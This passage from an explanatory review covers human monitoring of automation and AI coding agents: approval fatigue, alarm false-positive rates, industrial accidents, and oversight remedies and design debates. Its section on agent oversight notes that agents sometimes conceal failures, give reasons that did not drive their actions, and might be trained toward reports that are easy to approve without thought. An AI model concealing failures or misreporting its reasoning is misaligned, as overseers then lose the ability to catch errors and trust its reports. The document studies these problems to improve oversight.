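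Approving an agent's actions one at a time is much more like a traditional monitoring job. Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Most of these requests are harmless, they come at the agent's pace, and a dangerous one looks much like the rest. As a result, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests.

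By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 98 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so people evidently do push back when they can read something and form an opinion about it. However, they may reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous.

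Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

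Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with none of their own files at risk. Both are reasons to expect a better rate in real work, but it would have to be several times better for manual approval to give much protection.

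The fall from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, which we would expect if people grow more cautious about reporting rare signals. But testers who got through more than 50 requests in a session may have been clicking quickly from the start. The later group would then contain more careless people, and the rate could fall without anyone's behavior changing. Comparing the same testers early and late would settle this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command.

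Many users avoid permission requests altogether, which Parasuraman and Riley would call disuse. In June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to approve nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

### More output than anyone can read

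Even a reviewer who never got tired would not have time to check all the code that engineers now produce with AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's own data that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, the company put the rise at more than 45-fold. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) adds that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

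TecStudio calls this a 45-fold gain in productivity, but the figure measures how much code each engineer contributed. The study of 718 firms found that more code does not necessarily mean more finished projects. The jump from eight to 45 within months is also so large that the two figures may measure different things.

Either figure is a problem for whoever has to check the code. Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed half an hour to read what one engineer produced in a day. At the same speed, reading eight times as much would take four hours, and reading 45 times as much would take 22.5 hours. The company's staff couldn't keep checking everything as they used to. They could read less carefully, read only some of the changes, or have another AI system do the reading.

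The same thing happens with much smaller quantities. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw a program that marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the program tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline cases. This is sensible if the program's worst mistakes are where people expect them.

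### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go beyond the argument that overseeing agents is hard. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the abilities the work requires.

One argument for why people struggle to oversee AI agents starts from the premise that somebody has to supervise them while they run. Agents can do irreversible things, and because designers build them to choose their own steps, nobody can test every sequence in advance. But the supervisor has to follow a long, fast-moving record of plans, commands and results, usually while doing other work, and starts to approve things without much thought. The agent also takes over the tasks that kept the supervisor's skills in practice. The supervisor therefore becomes less able to spot mistakes, relies on the agent more,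 and gets even less practice.

They also suggest that the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to their output. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat approval as a sign of good work, training will favour agents that write confident, simplified reports, which would be even easier to approve without thinking.

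Researchers have measured some of these steps. Approval rates are very high, and people catch few of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did much the same. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies that found that people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal their failures.

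The evidence that abilities decline is weaker. The clearest case outside aviation is the Polish colonoscopy study, and the drop it found may have had other causes. Mitchell and colleagues also point to recordings showing weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used a chatbot to write essays, but that might only mean they were doing less of the writing at the time.

More importantly, these studies are about people who use AI to do their own work. To show that oversight itself does the damage, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and test how many faults they could still find. As far as the paper's evidence shows, nobody has done this for AI agents. The limited short-run evidence points slightly the other way. Dissanayake's programmers nearly doubled their success rate between rounds after seeing their results, and those who regularly delegated work to agents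 did no worse than the others. This is weak evidence, from 36 people in a single session, but it suggests that feedback can improve an overseer.

The training loop is a conjecture, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a possibility. It would occur only if tired overseers favoured a certain style of report, developers trained on those approvals, and the effect outweighed everything else in training. The first two conditions are plausible. If the loop operates, it would be hard to notice, because approval rates would rise just as they would if the agents were improving.

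Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Users who reject 39% of plans and approve 97% of commands may already be adapting by focusing on plans, where their attention can make a difference.

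### What the law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including programs that screen job applicants or mark exams. An ordinary coding agent would not usually fall in that class. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Article calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

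The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and exam marking, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objected to this kind of rule before the Act passed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee such systems and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He considers these policies worse than useless, because having a human in charge makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and gives the agency someone to blame when the algorithm goes wrong. Before using an algorithm, he argues, agencies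 should show that it is suitable and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed.

This objection applies most strongly to Article 14's duty to stay aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors, yet the flawed advice still lowered their scores. Other parts of the Article require things a designer can supply, such as a way to stop the system or undo its actions. Faas and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over one's own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. A provider can build in the power to intervene and help with the knowledge, but attention and motivation depend much more on how the organisation arranges the job.

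Green's objection goes too far if it means people can never oversee an algorithm. People who were better than the AI at a task improved on its answers by a good margin, and the advanced programmers caught more than half of the silent faults. A student who gets an unfair mark may also want somebody who can answer for it, whatever the effect on average accuracy. But a marker who had 15 seconds per answer can't explain the mark either. Green's demand for evidence would at least require the university to find out how many wrong marks its overseers catch in the time it gives them.

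## Which remedies help, and by how much?

Many attempts to improve monitoring start by giving part of the work to another machine. Bainbridge argued that people who must notice a rare event quickly need artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". An alarm can compare a reactor's temperature with its limit every second without tiring. But when faults are rare, most warnings from even a very accurate alarm will be false.

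### False alarms and rare faults

Suppose the chemical plant has a serious fault in one hour out of every 1,000. Its alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and, by mistake, in 1% of the hours without one. In 100,000 hours there are 100 faults, and the alarm detects 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 fault-free hours. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general:

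share of alarms that are real = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

Detecting every fault would barely change the share of alarms that are real, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share to about half.

In actual use, most alarms can be false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports that usually more than 90% of alarms are false in programs that monitor computer networks for intruders, and as many as 99% in many of them. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 2.56 million alarms included 187 audible ones per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, which even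 toothbrushing can trigger, and judged 88.8% of them false.

People tend to respond less often to alarms that are less reliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. The rest tended to answer all the alarms or none.

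Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are real and the operator answers a random quarter, three-quarters of the real ones go unanswered. The table applies this to the plant over 100,000 hours with 100 faults, using the bell curves of signal detection theory. The alarm's threshold rises with each row, which reduces false alarms but also misses more faults.

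| False-alarm rate | Faults detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Faults answered by an operator who matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 100 | 48% | 46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 10 | 89% | 74 |

On these assumptions, operators answer the most faults when they use the alarm that misses the most. A designer who tested the alarms without an operator would choose one that misses fewer faults, even though operators would answer fewer faults with it.

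The last column is close to a worst case, because an operator can usually look at the temperature before deciding. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies of people who worked on a second task while an imperfect program warned them of problems. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were real, people obeyed without checking about seven points more often and checked about five points less often. So people check more when an alarm is unreliable, if they have something to check it against, but each check takes time from the other task. The figures for checking alarms come from only three articles.

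The kind of error a warning system makes also matters. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared two warning systems that were both 60% reliable. When the errors were false alarms, pilots were slower to turn to the gauges after a warning. When the errors were misses, pilots watched the gauges themselves and looked less at the ground they were supposed to be searching.

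Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75%, and adds that people may keep relying on an aid below that level when they should ignore it. Neither number is much use for rare faults. The plant's alarm is right in 99% of hours, although 91% of its alarms are false, and an alarm with a cut wire would be right in 99.9% of hours because it would never sound and faults are so rare.

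People can also make poor use of an accurate aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that also showed how certain each of its answers was. The aid's sensitivity, d′, was 3, which for an unbiased observer means being right about 93% of the time. People combined the aid's answers with their own about as inefficiently as the least efficient method the researchers modelled, and much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

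Hospitals have reduced alarms by setting limits to suit each patient and preparing the skin so that electrodes stay in contact. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, cite earlier studies in which such measures cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%. Their own data, from three Swedish emergency departments, suggest that having fewer alarms would mainly speed up responses to the less severe ones. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to acknowledge less severe ones. The researchers estimate that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the response time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most severe alarms even when there are more alarms overall, but acknowledging an alarm does not necessarily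 help the patient, and the study could not tell which alarms were real.

Teaching people to handle alarms better has had a modest effect. In one set of intensive care units, nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and 46.9% afterwards, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. An alarm counted as dealt with effectively if a nurse checked it, interpreted it and acted on the cause.

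A cheaper measure is to tell people the base rate as a count rather than a probability. Schuler describes an experiment by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer in which 48 doctors estimated how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. They were right 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given counts of patients. A notice in the control room reading "about 9 in every 100 of these alarms are real" would apply the same idea, but it might also encourage operators to ignore all the alarms, including the real ones.

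### When the alarm fails

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the alarm software at the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy stalled just after 2.14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, shortly before a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The operators received no alarms from then on and took this to mean that the grid was healthy.

There were plenty of clues that the alarm system had failed. A neighbouring company phoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines. The two computers running the alarm software failed one after the other. Each failure automatically paged the company's computer engineers, who didn't tell the control room. The engineers restarted the main computer at 3.08 p.m., and its diagnostics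 indicated that every program was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation that oversaw the grid's reliability, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system.

FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. A simple one would sound when a regular "still working" signal from the software stopped. But as the restart showed, a program can run without doing anything useful, so it matters which part of the software sends the signal. A better test would feed in a simulated fault every few minutes and confirm that a warning reached the operator's screen.

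Adding more alarms helps only if they don't share a weakness. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The tank's gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m., according to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards. The tank had three alarms for rising levels, but all three depended on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the pipeline, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position, and the contractors had left the padlock off because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. The staff usually waited for alarms, and nobody noticed that the reading had stopped changing. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

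If three independent alarms each fail one time in 100, all three will fail together about one time in a million, but if they share a gauge, they will all fail whenever it does. The gauge at Buncefield had been sticking intermittently since August, so the staff already had a warning that no alarm would have improved on.

### Breaks, feedback and planted signals

People still have to do some monitoring because no alarm is good enough to detect every weapon in a suitcase or shadow on an X-ray. In Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break and a telephone call asking the watcher to try harder each brought detection back up. *The vigilance decrement* reports that feedback on performance also helped, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The call therefore probably helped because it interrupted the task, not because of what the caller asked.

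Shorter breaks also work. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins had people watch a clock-like display and also press a button whenever a light flashed. Without breaks, they missed more signals and reacted more slowly as the session went on. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

The benefit of short breaks depends on someone else keeping watch during them. Suppose breaks had kept Mackworth's volunteers at the 84% detection rate of their first half-hour, but left the clock unwatched for a tenth of the time. They would have caught about 76% of the signals, which is what they averaged over two hours without breaks.

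A relief observer also needs time to understand the current situation. The manual operators Bainbridge described came in at least 15 minutes early for this. If a plant swapped operators every 30 minutes and each spent the first 15 catching up, the person in charge would be poorly informed half the time. Rotation therefore suits jobs like baggage screening, where each bag can be judged on its own, better than control rooms. Breaks also can't help much where performance doesn't decline, as among the English radiologists who read mammograms in short batches.

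Feedback is harder to give in a control room than in an experiment. A researcher knows when a signal appeared, but nobody can tell an operator about a fault that everyone missed. Planted signals make feedback possible. For example, an airport system that adds fake weapons to its X-ray images can show screeners which ones they missed. The fakes also make targets seem less rare, which should make people less reluctant to report one.

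Signal detection theory offers a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon and the screener's d′ is 2.5. A screener who set the criterion to be right as often as possible would catch fewer than 1% of the weapons. If planted pictures raised the rate at which weapons appeared to one bag in 50, and the screener adjusted the criterion fully, the same person would catch 38%. False alarms would rise from almost none to about 25 in every 10,000 bags, because the screener would be flagging bags on weaker evidence rather than seeing weapons more clearly.

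Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method in 2007 with simulated luggage. They gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, between longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. The practice made people more willing to report a target, and this carried over into the periods when targets were rare. This is good evidence that the method works within a session, but it does not show how long the effect would last in a screener who had done the job for years and could recognise the planted pictures.

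Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work of AI agents and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss them. They also propose enforced breaks and rotation, but do not report a trial of planted errors with people who oversee agents. Planting errors would at least measure how often reviewers catch them, which approval rates do not. The measurement would be rough. A reviewer who caught 15 of 20 planted errors would have a detection rate somewhere between about 51% and 91%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove any that reviewers missed.

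Bainbridge had reservations about using artificial signals to keep operators alert. She warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Operators can accept a test of their own attention more easily than a controller deliberately made worse.

### Teaching people to check

People who know that a machine can fail still check it too little, so trainers have tried exposing them to failures. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey told one group that the diagnostic program could make mistakes and had another group experience some of those mistakes in training. The second group later checked more of the readings, but this did not reliably prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

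Training of this kind can also teach people the wrong failure rate. The planner at the chemical plant, whose program makes an ordinary error in one set of instructions in 300, loses a minute on average with every check. After seeing several failures in one afternoon of training, the planner might go back to checking everything. That would be a mistake if the program made only ordinary errors, but the right decision if it also made rare errors that wreck the reactor.

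Another approach is to give the task back to the person for a while. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried this in 1996 on the flight simulator used for the complacency experiments, with three half-hour sessions. People caught few of the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes. Some of them then took over the engine gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterward, they caught more failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. The method worked whether everyone in a group got the gauges back or only those who had been monitoring badly.

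Researchers call this adaptive automation when the computer assigns tasks in response to changes in the person or the situation. The result is encouraging because ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring after the automation came back on, but the experiment did not establish how often an operator would need manual work over months. A computer that handed back the gauges during a busy approach to an airport would also add work when the crew was least able to handle it, which was Earl Wiener's complaint about flight management computers.

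### Answering before the AI does

One way to make people think for themselves when they use an AI adviser is to hide its answer until they have given their own. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared this and other "cognitive forcing" methods, such as making people wait for the answer or ask for it, with showing the AI's advice and an explanation straight away. People followed wrong advice less often with the forcing methods, but they still sometimes followed it. They least liked the designs that helped them most. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may have needed it less.

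A later test with specialists was less favourable. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People who have committed to an answer may become attached to it.

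Having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can do more harm than good if the AI is accurate and committing first makes them overrule it more often whether or not it is right. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and committing first makes a doctor reject an extra 10% of its answers at random. The doctor would then reject about nine or ten more correct answers and at most one more wrong one. Committing first helps when people overrule the AI mainly where it is wrong, which is more likely on tasks they do at least as well as the AI.

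Working out the answer before checking the computer's means doing the work twice. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Someone who wrote a whole program before reviewing an agent's version would have no need for the agent. It seems worth trying to write down just a few expected results before reading the code, such as what a refund should do to a customer's total. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most people who missed a silent fault had never run a test that could have exposed it.

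### Explaining the answer

Many designers hope that people will catch more of an AI's mistakes if it gives reasons. The results are mixed, and much of the difference seems to come from how long an explanation takes to verify.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and people performed no better than when the AI showed only its confidence. By contrast, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance in a maze-solving task when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, makes it easy to see whether the AI's route goes through a wall.

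The planner's figures illustrate both effects. A two-minute check that catches 60% of errors is worth making if more than one set of instructions in 150 contains an error. An explanation that cut the check to half a minute would lower that threshold to one in 600. But if the explanation were also persuasive when the program was wrong, so that the check caught only 15% of errors, the threshold would return to one in 150.

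An explanation is most useful when it points to evidence the reader can check, such as a line in a contract or a test result. A fluent account of why the answer is right gives the reader nothing new to check. Mitchell and colleagues add that the explanation may be false, and that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions.

### Displays for taking over

The same distinction applies to displays that help people take over from a failed machine. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a lecture by Wickens (2021), describes two experiments in Singapore with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. A program advised them on how to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. After several periods of perfect advice, it advised sending one aircraft into another's path.

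The ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, so the controllers could not easily see altitudes. Half of them also had a side view showing each aircraft's altitude and the recommended manoeuvre. The program's first bad recommendation caused a large drop in the share of conflicts the controllers resolved, but the drop was much smaller with the side view. The side view also improved the controllers' awareness of the traffic and slightly improved performance while the program was still giving good advice.

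This is one of the more promising results for any remedy, because the participants had relevant experience and their routine work did not suffer. However, the side view gave the controllers altitude information they had previously lacked, and it might have helped them just as much with no program at all, so the study does not really test the effect of explaining the automation. The failure it tested was also bad advice, so the controllers did not have to take over from a program that had stopped.

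A more drastic remedy is to automate less of the task. Wickens also described an experiment in which people steered a simulated robotic arm. Some followed a guidance line on the screen, others watched an autopilot follow it, and others had no automation. When the line eventually led towards a table, people with the autopilot coped worst, while those steering along the line did nearly as well as those with no automation. But the guidance line helped less than the autopilot on normal runs, so this remedy gives up some of the benefit of automation.

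Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If a controller compensates for a clogging pipe without showing how hard it is working, the operator faces a sudden emergency when it reaches its limit. Displaying that effort gives the operator several nights' notice. She also supported a suggestion to send the most important readings to the operator through direct wiring, so that a computer failure would not remove the controls and the information together.

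### Practice by hand

A good display can't restore a skill that someone has lost. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that idea was "laughable". A very basic simulator is enough for learning how a plant generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one.

No trial in this literature has assigned some operators to regular practice and then compared how they handled real failures years later. The best evidence for regular practice comes from Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 airline pilots, whose accuracy when flying by hand depended more on recent practice than on their original training. But pilots who chose to fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with. Casner's smaller study suggests that practice should cover the mental tasks of flying as well as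 manual control, for instance by occasionally flying without the map display.

Half an hour of manual control in an eight-hour shift would leave the reactor under less steady control for about 6% of the time. Whether this is worth it depends on how often the automatic controller fails and how much worse an unpractised operator would perform, and few companies know either figure. Simulators avoid the risk, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted them to be used to teach general problem-solving. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

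Practice doesn't help when a failure unfolds within a few seconds. Bainbridge argued that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### Shared steering

In cars, drivers could get some steering practice without switching the automation off. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep steering assistance on when the driver steers a little to one side of the lane. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering when the driver does this, and the Tesla driver then has to switch the system back on. A driver who expects this interruption may hesitate to touch the wheel.

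IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 owners of four partial automation systems. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. When the car was passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners of systems with shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to choose to stay hands-free. When the trailer had been weaving, they were 48% less likely. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about what they would do with their hands.

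These differences are large, and hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain them, because each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. But people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from people who buy Teslas and General Motors cars, and the survey recorded what owners said they would do rather than what they did. Most owners also believed that their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. IIHS suggests that the design had influenced their habits without their noticing, which is possible. Recordings of the same people driving both kinds of car would be a much better test.

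### The remedies compared

Most of these remedies have had only short trials. The table separates those from the few with evidence from longer periods of real work.

| Remedy | Fault addressed | Strength of evidence | How long tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Ignored alarms | Good for cutting alarms, weak for better outcomes | In working hospitals | More missed faults if thresholds rise |
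| Alarm on the alarm | Unnoticed alarm failure | Accident investigations, no trial | Not tested | Another system to maintain |
| Breaks and rotation | Lapses on watch | Good for breaks in laboratories, little for rotation | Single watches, up to about two hours | Relief staff and handovers |
| Feedback | Lapses on watch | Good in laboratories | Single watches, up to about two hours | Someone must know the right answer |
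| Planted signals | Caution about rare events | Fair | Short sessions | More false alarms |
| Failures in training | Reduced checking | Fair for checking, weak for avoiding errors | Hours | Too much checking afterwards |
| Handing tasks back | Reduced checking | One good experiment | 90 minutes | Extra work, perhaps at a bad time |
| Answering before the AI | Reduced checking | Mixed | Short sessions | Effort, and rejecting good advice |
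| Explanations | Reduced checking | Mixed | Short sessions | Can make wrong answers persuasive |
| Displays of the underlying evidence | Poor takeover | Promising, from 48 people | Short simulator sessions | Another display to watch |
| Manual practice | Loss of skill | Correlations among pilots, no long trial | Recent flying in real work | Less steady control, or simulator time |
| Shared steering | Reluctance to step in | Weak, from stated intentions | One online survey | Possible confusion over who is steering |

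## Where do experts disagree about design and reliance?

The choice between remedies depends partly on questions that experiments haven't settled, such as whether a machine should be able to overrule its operator and whether anyone should have to watch it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have argued about such questions since the 1950s. No good survey has counted how many hold each view, so the evidence of what they think comes from their published arguments. Several who started these debates have since changed their minds.

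### Dividing the work or designing a team

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better. Designers have used such lists ever since to divide tasks between people and machines. At the chemical plant, a designer using such a list would assign steady adjustment of the cooling valve to the controller and unfamiliar faults to the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the approach with their stages and levels of automation.

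Stages and levels are attractive because designers can use them to predict the effects of a choice before they build anything. Wickens's example is equipment that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. It can display all nearby traffic, or only the aircraft that poses the greatest threat. If it also helps with the decision, it can offer a choice of climbing or turning left, or tell the pilots to climb. Wickens believes failures do more harm when the machine makes the decision, so a cautious designer might stop at displaying the threat.

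Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that no division of this kind can work, because automation changes the job the designer is dividing. They would replace the question of "who does what" with "How do we make them get along together?" Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, answer that people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need to.

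Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, took the idea further by asking what human teammates do for each other. Teammates agree, usually without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to warn each other before dropping out. They can predict and redirect each other's actions, and they keep checking that they understand the situation in the same way. During an army exercise, for instance, a commander called one of his staff to check that he had noticed a change on a shared display, because the display didn't show who had seen it. By these standards, the plant's controller is a poor teammate if it opens the cooling valve further every night and then drops out without warning.

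The strongest reply is that machines can't keep such an agreement. Klein and colleagues largely concede this, writing that no automation then in existence or on the horizon could fully enter into one, and that future machines might at best be teammates in the way a young child or novice can be. They also noticed that machines become harder to predict when they adapt to their users. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the comparison to teammates altogether and regards computers as tools that should support people's work.

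AI agents have weakened part of this reply. A coding agent can describe its plan, answer questions about it and revise it when someone objects, which no autopilot could do in 2004. But agents sometimes conceal their failures, so people may trust an agent that talks like a colleague more than they should.

The team approach also has a practical weakness. Making the controller's actions visible does not settle whether the controller should be allowed to cut the feed without permission. Levels of automation address that decision but leave out others. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance in research on levels when they were planning how crews would work in highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should handle the exchanges.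 They also warn against relying on teamwork or trust as the single big idea. The two approaches seem to address different questions, and a designer will usually face both.

Sheridan, who helped to invent the levels of automation, now makes modest claims for them. Shneiderman quotes him as saying in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes a later commentary in which he argues that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan also calls Fitts's list well out of date, because sensors and computers have overtaken people at many of the things Fitts thought people did better.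 Wickens has kept closer to the original position.

### Too much automation or too little feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that crews lose track of automated aircraft because the machines give them too little feedback, not because the aircraft have too much automation.

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, the flying would still have been automated. But a first officer who had to keep correcting more and more would probably have wondered aloud what was happening, and the crew would have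 started looking for the cause much earlier.

Norman also describes a crash in which automation played no part, so taking out the autopilot would not have helped the crew. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low on Cape Cod while its captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack. The first officer called out warnings and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. The same problem had appeared in an earlier United Airlines simulator study, where a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground when captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach.

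These examples support Norman's claim that silence is dangerous, but they also weaken his imaginary comparison, since human colleagues can be silent too. The 747 pilots also had some information, because the autopilot moved their control wheels and they could in principle have seen it working harder. Norman acknowledges this, and says that nobody yet knew how to present such feedback well. Klein and colleagues explain that an ordinary alarm is a poor substitute because, if it goes off whenever the autopilot's corrections pass a fixed limit, it will often sound too early, when nothing is wrong, or too late to be useful.

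Charles Billings, a physician and NASA scientist, put more weight on who has the final say. In guidelines for NASA in 1991, he argued for "human-centred automation". He reasoned that pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, so they must be in command, and to be in command they must be involved and well informed. He therefore agreed with Norman about feedback, but a pilot can be fully informed about a machine and still be unable to stop it. His principles fit the "soft" limits of the Boeing 777, which a crew can override, better than the firmer limits of the A320.

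The case against Billings is that people with the final say sometimes use it badly. Jets that keep pilots within safe limits have had far fewer fatal losses of control. Shneiderman adds examples from outside aviation, such as devices that stop a car from starting when the driver's breath contains too much alcohol.

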